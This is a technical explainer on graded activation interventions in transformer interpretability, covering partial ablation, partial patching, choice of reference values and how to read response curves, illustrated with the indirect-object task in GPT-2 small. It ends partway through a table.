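# Partial Ablation and Partial Patching: Graded Interventions on Neural Network Activations

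## Background: replacing an activation wholly or in part

Partial ablation and partial patching are experimental methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Normally in such experiments, a researcher runs the network on an input, completely replaces one of the vectors of numbers it computes along the way (an *activation*), lets the run finish, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. In the partial versions, the researcher moves the vector only a fraction of the way toward its replacement and repeats the run for several fractions. The results form a curve of the change in output against the fraction, rather than the single number that a complete replacement gives.

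### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Each token position has a vector called the *residual stream*, which initially represents the token and its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back.

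Two kinds of component add to the stream. An *attention head* computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at the current position. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network) works on one position at a time, applying a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and a second matrix multiplication. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream at the last position into one raw score, or *logit*, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

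Components only add to the residual stream, so its final state is a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum too, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. In practice, a normalisation step rescales the whole sum before the final matrix is applied. This is why it makes sense to remove or exchange the output of a single head.

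The running example is a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced through GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Each sentence names two people, then repeats one of them as the giver of something. The correct next word is the other name, the indirect object. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". The usual measure of success is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and GPT-2 small gave that name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

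### Replacing one activation

To test whether a particular head contributes to the answer "Mary", a researcher can replace the head's activation and measure the output. Observing the activation is not enough, because it can carry information that nothing later in the network uses. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out a limit of editing the prompt instead: swapping the repeated name for a third one tests whether the model is sensitive to the repetition, but does not identify where or how the model uses it. In the causal inference notation that Ferrando and colleagues adopt, f(x | do(h = r)) is the output on input x when the researcher sets the head's activation h to another value r.

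The rest of the network is usually said to be held fixed, meaning that the weights, the prompt and everything computed before the intervention stay the same, and the researcher sets no other activation by hand. The later layers still run as usual on the altered residual stream, so their activations do change. The measured effect therefore includes how later components respond, including any compensation for what was removed.

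*Ablation* replaces the activation with an uninformative value, typically zero or the mean over a dataset. *Activation patching* replaces it with the value the same part of the network takes on another input. *What is activation patching?*, in the documentation for the software library graphpatch, makes roughly the same distinction between constants and activations from other runs, but usage varies. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also count replacement with zeros, means or random noise as activation patching, while *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes reserving the term for values from a second input.

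The second input should closely match the first. For the Mary and John sentence, Nanda uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which differs by only one word and has the answer "John". GPT-2 small presumably does other computation on such a sentence, such as predicting that a name should come next, and most of that should be the same whichever name is repeated. The main reason to use patching, according to Nanda's *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023), is that a closely matched pair controls for this shared computation and isolates the computation that differs between the two sentences.

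The first sentence is the *clean* prompt and the second, though also a well-formed sentence, is the *corrupted* prompt. The second comes from the same family of prompts with the names swapped, so its logit difference, still measured as "Mary" minus "John", should average about −3.56. The logit differences of the two unpatched runs would then differ by about 7, and patching measures how much of that gap one activation accounts for.

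### Noising and denoising

Activation patching has two forms. In *noising*, the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted run, to see which replacements stop the model from answering "Mary". *Denoising* inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run, to see which replacements restore that answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use denoising with three runs: the clean prompt to save its activations, the corrupted prompt for comparison, and the corrupted prompt again with a single saved activation inserted.

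Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show the difference with a small example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the example, component C produces the right output only if A and B both supply the right input. Corrupting A in a clean run breaks the output, so noising finds A. Restoring A in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses A. If C needs only A *or* B, the results are reversed, because corrupting A does no harm while B is intact and restoring A alone is sufficient. Transformers contain both arrangements, and the backup heads in the Mary and John task are an example of the "or" case.

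### Moving part of the way

All of these replacements have a graded form. Let h be the activation in the run that the researcher intervenes on, and r the *reference value*, the vector that would replace it. For a *strength* α between 0 and 1, the inserted vector is

h(α) = (1 − α)h + αr

For instance, with h = (4, 2) and r = (0, 6), a strength of 0.25 gives (3, 3). If r is zero, the formula multiplies h by 1 − α. If r is a mean, it multiplies the deviation of h from that mean by the same factor. In noising, h is the head's output on the clean prompt and r is its output on the corrupted prompt. In denoising, h is the output on the corrupted prompt and r is the output on the clean one.

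For each α, the researcher finishes the run and records an output measure M(α), such as the logit difference. The plot of M(α) against α is the *response curve*. The line plots already common in patching papers usually show how the output varies with the layer of the patch instead, according to *PatchLens* (2026). A binary intervention records only M(0) and M(1), and their difference is the *endpoint effect*.

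If M depended linearly on the activation, the response curve would be a straight line and its two ends would determine every point between them. A head's direct contribution to the logits is close to linear, but its output also passes through later normalisation steps, attention weights and MLPs, which are not linear, so the ends do not determine the middle. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that completely removing certain attention heads made a model comply less often with jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round its safety training), while rescaling the output of such heads by various factors, including one half, gave weak and inconsistent changes. Only one of the rescalings lies between the untouched run and complete removal, so this is thin evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does show that halving a head's output need not have half the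 effect of removing it.

Graded noising and denoising move the head's activation along the same line segment from opposite ends, so noising at 0.3 and denoising at 0.7 insert the same vector. Their effects can still differ because the rest of the run uses the clean prompt in noising and the corrupted prompt in denoising. In the arrangement where C needs both A and B, increasing the strength of noising on A takes the output from right to wrong, while denoising A has no effect at any strength. The two curves mirror each other only when the patch covers everything that later computation depends on, such as the residual streams at all token positions after a given layer.

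Papers differ on which end of the scale is zero. In this report, α = 0 always means the untouched run and α = 1 means complete replacement. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* instead multiplies the head's output by α, so α = 0 is full ablation. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that takes images as well as text, does the same with a factor s, where zero is a knockout, values between 0 and 1 attenuate, and values above 1 amplify. Subtracting either factor from 1 converts it to the scale used here. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a straight path, is also reversed in Ferrando and colleagues' account, where the path runs from a baseline at 0 to the real input at 1. A reader who misses the reversal will mistake a sharp change near the real activation for one near the replacement.

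### The normalised effect

Logit differences vary from prompt to prompt and model to model, so it is convenient to express each point of the curve as a share of the endpoint effect:

E(α) = (M(0) − M(α)) / (M(0) − M(1))

E is 0 for the untouched run and 1 for complete replacement, whatever the units of M. Suppose fully noising a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5, but noising it at half strength lowers it only to 3.3. Then E(0.5) is 0.2 divided by 2.0, so moving the activation half the distance produces 10% of the full effect.

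The patching literature uses a similar ratio with a different denominator. Zhang and Nanda divide the effect of a patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. On that scale, the head in the example scores 2 out of roughly 7, or 0.29, at full strength, where E(1) is 1 by construction. Their ratio measures how much of the behaviour the head accounts for, while E(α) measures how the head's own effect builds up, so a paper that reports only E(α) can make a trivial head look as important as a vital one. Zhang and Nanda's ratio can also exceed 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that replacing the entire state at a complete cut through the network (a set of activations that everything from input to output must pass through) restores exactly the gap between the runs. If the cut is incomplete, a patch can restore more than the gap. In one of seven models in a sentiment task, patching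 two word positions restored 120.3% and 121.7% of the gap at two neighbouring layers.

A more serious problem with E(α) arises when the endpoint effect is close to zero. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three heads that chiefly write the correct name into the output in a version of the Mary and John task. The logit difference moved by only 0.28 from its original 2.57 because backup heads compensated. A change of 0.1 in M(α) is small relative to 2.57, but dividing it by 0.28 shifts the normalised effect by 36 percentage points. If the endpoint effect is even smaller, sampling error can flip the sign of the denominator and invert the curve. If the output changes at intermediate strengths but returns to its starting value at α = 1, the ratio is undefined even though the intervention has an effect.

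Some papers guard against near-zero denominators. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that answer questions about bar charts, leaves its ratio unclipped and confirms that no sample has a denominator below 0.000001. This rules out division by zero, but a denominator of 0.01 would pass the check and still produce extreme ratios. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies models made by merging others, averages the numerator and the denominator over prompts before dividing. Doing the same helps with response curves. For example, suppose two prompts have endpoint effects of 2 and 0.01, and effects at half strength of 1 and 0.05. The separate ratios are 0.5 and 5, with a mean of 2.75, while the ratio of the means is 0.52. Averaging first does not help if the mean endpoint effect is itself near zero, in which case M(α) should be plotted in its own units.

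### Other things called partial or graded

Researchers also speak of partial ablation when they ablate *some of the units* and leave the others alone. The experiments in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) disable 4, 6 or all 8 of the heads in a layer. This gives a graded series, but only the number of heads varies, and each chosen head is ablated completely. Patching a subspace is similar, in that the researcher replaces the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions and keeps the rest. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) suppresses runaway repetition with a method that has two parameters. ρ sets the share of the residual stream's coordinates to change, and α sets how far to shrink them. Only α is a strength in the sense of the formula above.

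When *adding noise*, researchers can also vary the amount. Zhang and Nanda examine a common recipe, which adds random numbers to the input vectors of key tokens, with a spread three times the standard deviation of those vectors. The amount matters a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise the model can recover the right completion. But each draw moves the vector in a new direction, so adding more noise does not bring it closer to any particular r.

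*Steering* adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. *FearCaut-Qwen* does this alongside its knockouts and also writes the steering coefficient as α, but this α is not a fraction of a distance. A steering coefficient of 1 does not generally mark a complete intervention. If the direction is r − h, steering is the same as graded replacement up to α = 1, but steering can continue past that point. For example, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* subtracts an interaction term from the residual stream at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, where 1 removes the term exactly and 2 leaves its negative.

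The most confusing overlap in terminology is with Li and Janson (2024). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* formally defines "partial ablation", but in a different sense. It calls an ablation *total* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, such as zero, a dataset mean or the activation from an unrelated prompt. An ablation is *partial* if the replacement can depend on the input. Patching from a matched corrupted prompt is therefore partial in this sense even at α = 1, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and its activation may reveal some of those words.

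The two senses of "partial" overlap at intermediate strengths. For any α below 1, the vector h(α) still contains (1 − α)h, which depends on the input, so every graded intervention short of its endpoint is also partial by their definition, even one that moves toward zero. In principle, such an intervention deletes no information, because anyone who knew r and α could solve for h exactly. A mean ablation at α = 0.9 leaves the original signal at a tenth of its strength, and how much the output degrades depends on what the later layers can do with that weakened signal.

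## What the activation is moved toward

Strength is the fraction of the distance that the activation moves toward a target, so the effect of α = 0.5 depends on the target. Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is 10.2 on the clean prompt and 9.8 on the corrupted prompt, with a mean of 10.0 over the dataset. At half strength, the coordinate becomes 5.1 when moved toward zero, 10.1 toward the mean, and 10.0 toward its counterfactual value of 9.8. If the coordinate normally stays between 9.5 and 10.5, only 5.1 is far outside that range.

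The three response curves also cover very different distances. Complete counterfactual replacement changes the coordinate by 0.4, which is less than 4% of the distance to zero. A researcher who ablates toward zero in steps of 0.1 gets 9.18 at the first step, already past both the mean and the counterfactual. If the output changes sharply at that step, the researcher cannot tell from the curve whether the later layers depended on the small difference between the two prompts or reacted to a value lower than any they normally receive. Real activations have many coordinates, and the straight line from an activation to zero usually passes through neither the mean nor the counterfactual.

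### Zero, means, other inputs and fitted constants

*Zero ablation* tests how the network behaves when a component adds nothing to the residual stream. It suits pruning, which aims to delete the component permanently. As a test of what the component computes, it has the drawback of removing the component's constant output along with the part that varies from prompt to prompt. In the example, about 10 of the 10.2 is present on every prompt, and later layers may rely on it as a fixed offset. Li and Janson point out that zero would be a neutral value in a network trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. They advise against retraining a network with dropout for this purpose, because that would produce a different network, which would probably spread each computation over more components.

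*Mean ablation* keeps the constant part and removes what distinguishes this prompt from the others, so its effect depends on the dataset. A mean over Mary and John sentences can still carry what those sentences have in common, such as the expectation that a name comes next, while a mean over general text would mostly lose it. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 samples. Because the sentences vary in length, the mean at the last position of the longest sentence would be that sentence's own activation, so they pool the later positions, which only some of the sentences reach.

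The reference value can also come from another input. In *resample ablation*, the researcher draws that input at random from the dataset to test whether it matters which prompt the activation came from. Using a matched corrupted prompt instead tests only the effect of the one difference between the two prompts. In both cases, the reference value is one the component produces on some input, but it carries information about that input. Averaging the results of many random draws generally differs from mean ablation, because it averages the network's outputs, whereas mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the network on the result. The two agree if everything after the component is linear.

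Finally, the researcher can move the activation toward a fitted constant. Li and Janson's *optimal ablation* uses the constant that changes the network's output least on average, to estimate how well the network could do without information from the component.

### When the mean is halfway to the counterfactual

In the example, moving the activation all the way to the mean gives 10.0, and so does moving it halfway to the counterfactual. This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose a component takes only two values, *a* and *b*, and each occurs on half of the prompts. The dataset mean is then their midpoint:

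m = (a + b)/2 = h(½), where h(α) = (1 − α)a + αb

Complete mean ablation is therefore the same intervention as half-strength counterfactual patching. More generally, moving an activation toward the mean with strength α is the same as moving it toward the counterfactual with strength α/2, so the whole mean-ablation curve is the first half of the counterfactual curve, stretched to twice its width.

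The choice of target can make the same component look vital or irrelevant. Suppose the output stays the same until the activation is 60% of the way from *a* to *b*, then switches to the other answer. Counterfactual patching at full strength shows a large effect, but mean ablation shows none at any strength because it moves the activation at most halfway to *b*. A component can therefore decide the answer even if mean ablation shows no effect.

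The equivalence fails if one value is more common than the other. If a share p of the prompts have the value *a*, the mean is pa + (1 − p)b, which lies a fraction 1 − p of the way from *a* to *b*. With 10.2 on 90% of prompts and 9.8 on the rest, the mean is 10.16. Complete mean ablation then moves the common value a tenth of the way to its counterfactual and the rare value nine tenths of the way. An average over all prompts therefore mixes many slight interventions with a few nearly complete ones.

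With three or more values, the mean generally does not lie on the line between any two of them. If an activation is equally often (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), the mean is (1, 1), and no strength of counterfactual patching produces that vector. Most heads probably resemble this case, since their outputs vary with names, wording and position as well as with the feature under study. A matched prompt preserves most of the variation from names, wording and position, while a dataset mean averages it away. To get the midpoint of the two values, a researcher can average each matched pair separately.

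The midpoint may also be a value that the component rarely or never takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, show a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose values cluster around two nonzero peaks. They propose *peak ablation*, which sorts a neuron's values into narrow bins and replaces the activation with the centre of the fullest bin. The replacement is always a common value, but the method works poorly when there are two peaks. If they are equally high, the choice between them is arbitrary. Whichever is chosen, activations already near that peak hardly change, and the effect on the rest is close to fully replacing them with activations from a counterfactual prompt.

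Pochinkov and colleagues compared the methods by ablating random sets of attention neurons (single coordinates of a head's internal output) in three language models and an image classifier. Ablating half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B lowered its next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. These results are close because most of the neurons have values centred on zero, so the three constants are nearly equal. In the image classifier, the differences were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons ablated, the order reversed, and accuracy was 6.4% with peak ablation, 10.5% with mean ablation and 11.2% with zero ablation.

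Resampling reduced accuracy far more in Mistral, to between 17.9% and 27.0%. But the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. They were less typical of the network's normal operation than activations from ordinary text would have been, so the result is only weak evidence about resampling from the dataset itself.

### The constant that does the least damage

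Li and Janson begin their argument for a fitted constant by distinguishing two ways a replacement can hurt performance. *Deletion* removes information that the original activation carried about the input, while *spoofing* inserts information that was not there before. The inserted value may make the network treat one input as another, or it may conflict with what other components have computed and produce a combination that did not occur in training.

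They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, this also removes the correct information but puts wrong information in its place, so the classifier gives all its probability to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

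Optimal ablation is meant to leave as little spoofing as possible. If M(X) is the network's normal output distribution on a random input X, and M(X, a) is its output when the component is set to a constant *a*, the optimal constant is

a\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X))

where L is the loss, usually KL divergence. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. Such a method amounts to drawing a value from some fixed distribution, so its expected loss is an average of the losses that those values would give as constants. An average cannot be lower than the lowest loss any constant achieves. This covers zero, the mean and random resampling. All of them delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimum to spoofing.

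The fitted constant is the mean when the output depends linearly on the activation, the linear map does not vary with the activation it acts on, and the loss is squared error. Otherwise, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

One study compared optimal ablation with zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling on each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small in the Mary and John task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. If the difference is due to spoofing, most of the loss from the other three methods on a typical component comes from the replacement value.

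The median ratio against counterfactual replacement, which used the same sentences with random other names, was 88.9%. The averages over all components were 0.0035 for optimal ablation, 0.0296 for counterfactual replacement, 0.0405 for the mean, 0.0559 for resampling and 0.0584 for zero. Counterfactual replacement is therefore close to optimal for the typical component but about eight times worse on average, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual replacement's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

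The choice also matters for whole circuits. A *circuit* is a subset of the connections between components that is supposed to be enough for a task, and researchers test it by ablating every other connection. Li and Janson searched for circuits by training a mask over the connections. Among circuits that kept 1,000 of the 32,491 connections, the lowest loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

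Li and Janson also evaluated the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the manual one. With each of the other methods, the search found circuits that were smaller than the manual one and had 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because the manual circuit came from a detailed study and should be nearly right. It is some evidence, but it assumes that the manual circuit is nearly complete, which is one of the things circuit ablation is supposed to check. The optimal constants are also extra parameters fitted to the task, so some of the low loss may come from the fitting.

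The main objection to optimal ablation is that the best constant may itself be an unusual value, because gradient descent minimizes the loss without keeping the constant near activations that the component produces. A head writes to only a small subspace of the residual stream, so an unrestricted constant could also add something in directions the head can never write to. Li and Janson prevent this by fitting the constant inside the head, before the matrix that maps its output into the stream. The constant can still have an unusual size or combine coordinates in an unusual way.

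Li and Janson also reply, more broadly, that almost any intervention inside a network is unnatural by this standard. The value of one neuron is usually almost predictable from the others in its layer, so changing it alone creates a combination that would almost never occur. They judge an intervention by whether later computation processes the replacement as equivalent to the original or as evidence of something else. This is a fair objection to requiring that every inserted value be natural, but it does not show that the optimal constant is neutral. A constant could keep the loss low by pushing the network toward answers that are common in the task, and they accept that some spoofing may remain.

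The optimal constant minimises the loss at α = 1, but not necessarily at partial strengths. The proof depends on the replacement being independent of the input, and at α = 0.5 half of the original activation is still present. Moving the activation halfway toward the optimal constant can therefore do more harm than moving it halfway toward the mean. A researcher could fit a new constant at each strength, but the activation would then no longer move along a single straight line.

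### How far the choice changes published results

Two recent studies repeated their main experiments with different reference values. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for residual-stream units that respond to grammatical errors in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they used 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to find the 1% of units whose activation differed most in size between the two. They then ablated these units and tested on another 500 pairs whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

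Zero ablation lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, and mean ablation lowered it by 7.88. The drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues explain that mean activations in the five models were within about 0.0001 of zero, which made the two interventions practically identical, while the means in GPT2-XL were often well away from zero. The high correlations are therefore evidence that the two reference values were nearly the same in those models, and GPT2-XL is a better guide to how the methods compare when the values differ.

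Mean ablation and zero ablation may have agreed partly because of how the mean was computed. The paper describes it as an average over all units in all layers, which could be a single number shared by every unit. That average can be close to zero even if many units have means far from zero, because positive and negative values cancel. Ablating each unit toward its own mean might have agreed less well with zero ablation.

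The random controls changed much more than the main result. Zeroing a random 1% of units reduced performance by only 1.68 points, but setting random units to the mean reduced it by 5.82. The difference in damage between selected and random units therefore fell from about 6 points to about 2. If the two methods were nearly identical in five of the seven models, nearly all of the extra damage from ablating random units must have come from Gemma and GPT2-XL, at roughly 14 points each. A conclusion about which units matter can thus be more sensitive to the reference value than the raw effect of ablating them is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also repeated its zero-ablation experiments with means, and reports that its conclusions about circuits in five models held.

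The second study includes counterfactual values. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether tasks of the same kind depend on the same MLP neurons. They took the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task and replaced their activations during another task. For counterfactual replacement they used paired prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they compared this with mean and zero ablation of the same neurons. When both tasks belonged to the same domain, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

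| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Ablation did more harm within a domain than across domains under all three methods, so the choice of reference value affects the size of the main finding but not whether it holds. Counterfactual replacement did about three to eight times as much damage as mean ablation. Han and colleagues expected it to do the most damage, because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer, while a mean is uninformative. They also argue against using zero because it lies outside the normal range of activations, but zero did less damage than the mean in two of the four domains.

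Two features of the design enlarge the gap. Han and colleagues selected neurons using a gradient-based estimate of counterfactual replacement's effect, which favours neurons where that effect is large. Accuracy also exaggerates differences near the point where the answer changes. Suppose the logit difference on a prompt is 3 and changes linearly with the activation, and counterfactual replacement lowers it by 4. If the activation has two equally common values, their mean is halfway between them, so mean ablation lowers the logit difference by 2. Only counterfactual replacement makes the answer wrong, so accuracy shows a complete effect for it and none for mean ablation, although the effects on the logit difference differ only by a factor of two.

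In Li and Janson's averages, counterfactual replacement ranks below both zero ablation and mean ablation, the opposite of this order. The experiments differ in what the counterfactual prompts contain. Han and colleagues use alternative prompts that make a specific rival answer correct, and they test whether the model still ranks the original answer above it. Li and Janson put random names into the sentence, so the inserted activations mostly favour names that the original prompt does not mention. They measure the change in the whole output distribution. Even the label "counterfactual" is therefore too vague for the far end of a response curve unless the researcher also says what the paired prompt changes.

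## How to read a response curve, and what can mislead

Suppose the logit difference on a prompt is 4 in the untouched run and 0 after complete replacement. The endpoint effect is a drop of 4, but many curves have these endpoints. The table gives the logit difference along four of them.

| Curve | Formula | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4(1 − α) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
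| Early-falling | 4(1 − α)² | 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Late-falling | 4(1 − α²) | 4 | 3.75 | 3 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Humped | 4(1 − α)(1 + 2α) | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |

The *initial slope* is the rate of change at α = 0. It is −4 per unit of strength for the straight curve, −8 for the early-falling one, 0 for the late-falling one and +4 for the humped one. It predicts the effect of a very small intervention well, but it can be a poor guide to complete replacement. Extrapolating it to α = 1 would give twice the actual effect for the early-falling component, no effect for the late-falling one and the wrong sign for the humped one.

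The *strength at half effect* is the α at which the normalised effect E(α) first reaches 0.5. It is 0.5 for the straight curve, 0.29 for the early-falling one, 0.71 for the late-falling one and 0.81 for the humped one. The *steepest slope* is −4 everywhere on the straight curve, −8 at the start of the early-falling one, −8 at the end of the late-falling one and −12 at the end of the humped one. The size of the steepest slope divided by the endpoint effect is 1 for a straight line and grows as the change becomes concentrated in a narrower range of α.

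A *plateau* needs a stated tolerance, because real curves are rarely exactly flat. If the tolerance is 5% of the endpoint effect, the late-falling curve has a plateau up to α = 0.22, although it falls at every strength above zero.

A curve has a *reversal* where its slope changes sign, as the humped curve does at α = 0.25. It has an *overshoot* where E(α) exceeds 1, meaning that partial replacement changes the output more than complete replacement does. If half strength took the logit difference to −1 and full strength left it at 0, E(0.5) would be 1.25. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) instead uses "overshoot" to mean moving an activation past its counterfactual value, which is α > 1 on the scale used here.

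Some papers summarise only whether the response grows consistently with strength. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which changes learned features in vision models, uses a strict test that requires each increase in strength to raise the response by more than 0.000001. It also uses a looser measure, the Spearman rank correlation between strength and response, which compares only their order. If the response is the drop in logit difference, the straight, early-falling and late-falling curves all pass the strict test and have a rank correlation of 1, so neither measure distinguishes them. The humped curve fails the strict test but still has a rank correlation of 0.82 over the five strengths in the table. A curve with a single abrupt step never reverses, but it also fails the strict test because it is flat on both sides of the step.

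Where a shape occurs on the scale also matters. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) rescales selected attention heads in eight models and reports monotonic curves in four, mild saturation in two and non-monotonic curves in the two versions of Llama. The drop in the Llama models comes only when the heads are amplified to three times their normal output, so it is not evidence that partial removal has a non-monotonic effect.

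### Reducing two inputs together

Two small units show how a curve can reflect what a network computes. Each has inputs x and y, both 1 in the untouched run. The OR unit outputs min(1, x + y), so one intact input is enough for full output. The AND unit outputs ReLU(x + y − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it needs both inputs. Moving both inputs toward zero at the same strength gives x = y = 1 − α, and the outputs become

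OR: min(1, 2 − 2α)  AND: ReLU(1 − 2α)

The OR unit stays at 1 until α = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0. The AND unit starts falling immediately, reaches 0 at α = 0.5 and stays there. Removing both inputs completely takes either unit from 1 to 0, so the joint binary test gives the same result for both.

However, removing one input at a time would distinguish AND gates from OR gates, as noising did in the earlier example with components A and B. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this kind of comparison on GPT-2 small in the Mary and John task. They add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. They remove one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component, and measure the KL divergence in the output. For AND gates, removing one connection changes the output about as much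 as removing two. For OR gates, removing one changes it little, and for ADDER gates, removing two changes it much more than removing one.

Part of that result follows from how Chen and colleagues sorted the connections. They classified a connection as OR if they found it by denoising but not by noising, so removing one such connection should have little effect. The contrast between AND and ADDER gates is better evidence, because they did not sort connections by the effect of removing two at once.

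The graded joint curve also gives an estimate of the surplus, meaning how much more input the unit receives than it needs. With n equal inputs, any one of which is sufficient, the OR unit's output is min(1, n(1 − α)), which stays flat until α = 1 − 1/n. The plateau ends at α = 0.5 for two inputs and at α = 0.75 for four. But a single input x feeding a unit that computes min(1, 2x) gives the same curve as the two-input OR unit. A plateau under joint reduction is therefore evidence of surplus input, though single ablations are still needed to find out whether the surplus comes from several components.

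Some OR and AND units have response curves without sharp corners. For example, the expressions x + y − xy and xy match OR and AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. As both inputs shrink together from 1 to 0, the expressions equal 1 − α² and (1 − α)², which are the late-falling and early-falling curves in the table, divided by four. A unit's logic does not determine its response curve, because the curve also depends on how the network implements that logic for values between 0 and 1.

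If only one input is moved, the response curve doesn't show the corners. With y intact, the AND unit's output is 1 − α, a straight line, and the OR unit's output is always 1. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure how a component's effect depends on the rest of the model by subtracting its denoising effect from its noising effect. They call the difference the *interaction*, which is −1 for the OR unit and +1 for the AND unit. In GPT-2 small, they find a negative interaction for a head that copies the correct name to the output and a positive one for a head that directs later heads away from the repeated name.

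As each head's patched activation moves from its clean value toward its counterfactual, the mean interaction grows roughly in proportion to the distance. Its size provably depends on how far the component moves, how much the rest of the model's state differs between the two prompts, and how curved the later computation is. Sharp thresholds can still be present when the growth is proportional. The same calculation on the toy units gives an interaction of −α for OR and +α for AND, both exactly proportional to α, even though both units have a corner. The corners appear in the output only when both inputs shrink.

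### An effect only in the middle

A binary test can also miss a dependence completely. For example, a network can compute |2x − 1| with two neurons, as ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x). As x goes from 1 to 0, the first neuron turns off and then the second turns on, so the output is 1 at α = 0, 0 at α = 0.5 and 1 again at α = 1. The endpoint effect is zero, even though the initial slope is −2 and the largest change is 1.

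Here, the binary test that replaces 1 with 0 fails. If both values are equally common, the dataset mean is 0.5, and complete mean ablation changes the output to 0. This is the reverse of the earlier case, where mean ablation missed a component that counterfactual patching found.

It is less clear whether the component matters to the model. If x is only ever 0 or 1 on real inputs, the output is always 1, and the researcher can correctly conclude that swapping the two values makes no difference. The dip then describes how the network would treat a value it never receives. If some inputs produce values near 0.5, the binary test has missed something the network uses. The response curve doesn't show which case holds, so the researcher also has to look at the distribution of x over ordinary inputs.

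### When the output measure makes the shape

A threshold in a plot need not be a threshold in the network. Suppose the logit difference falls in a straight line from 4 to −4, and only the two names have appreciable probability. The same five runs give these values:

| α | Logit difference | Probability of correct name | Its logarithm | KL divergence from untouched output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
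| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.07 | Yes |
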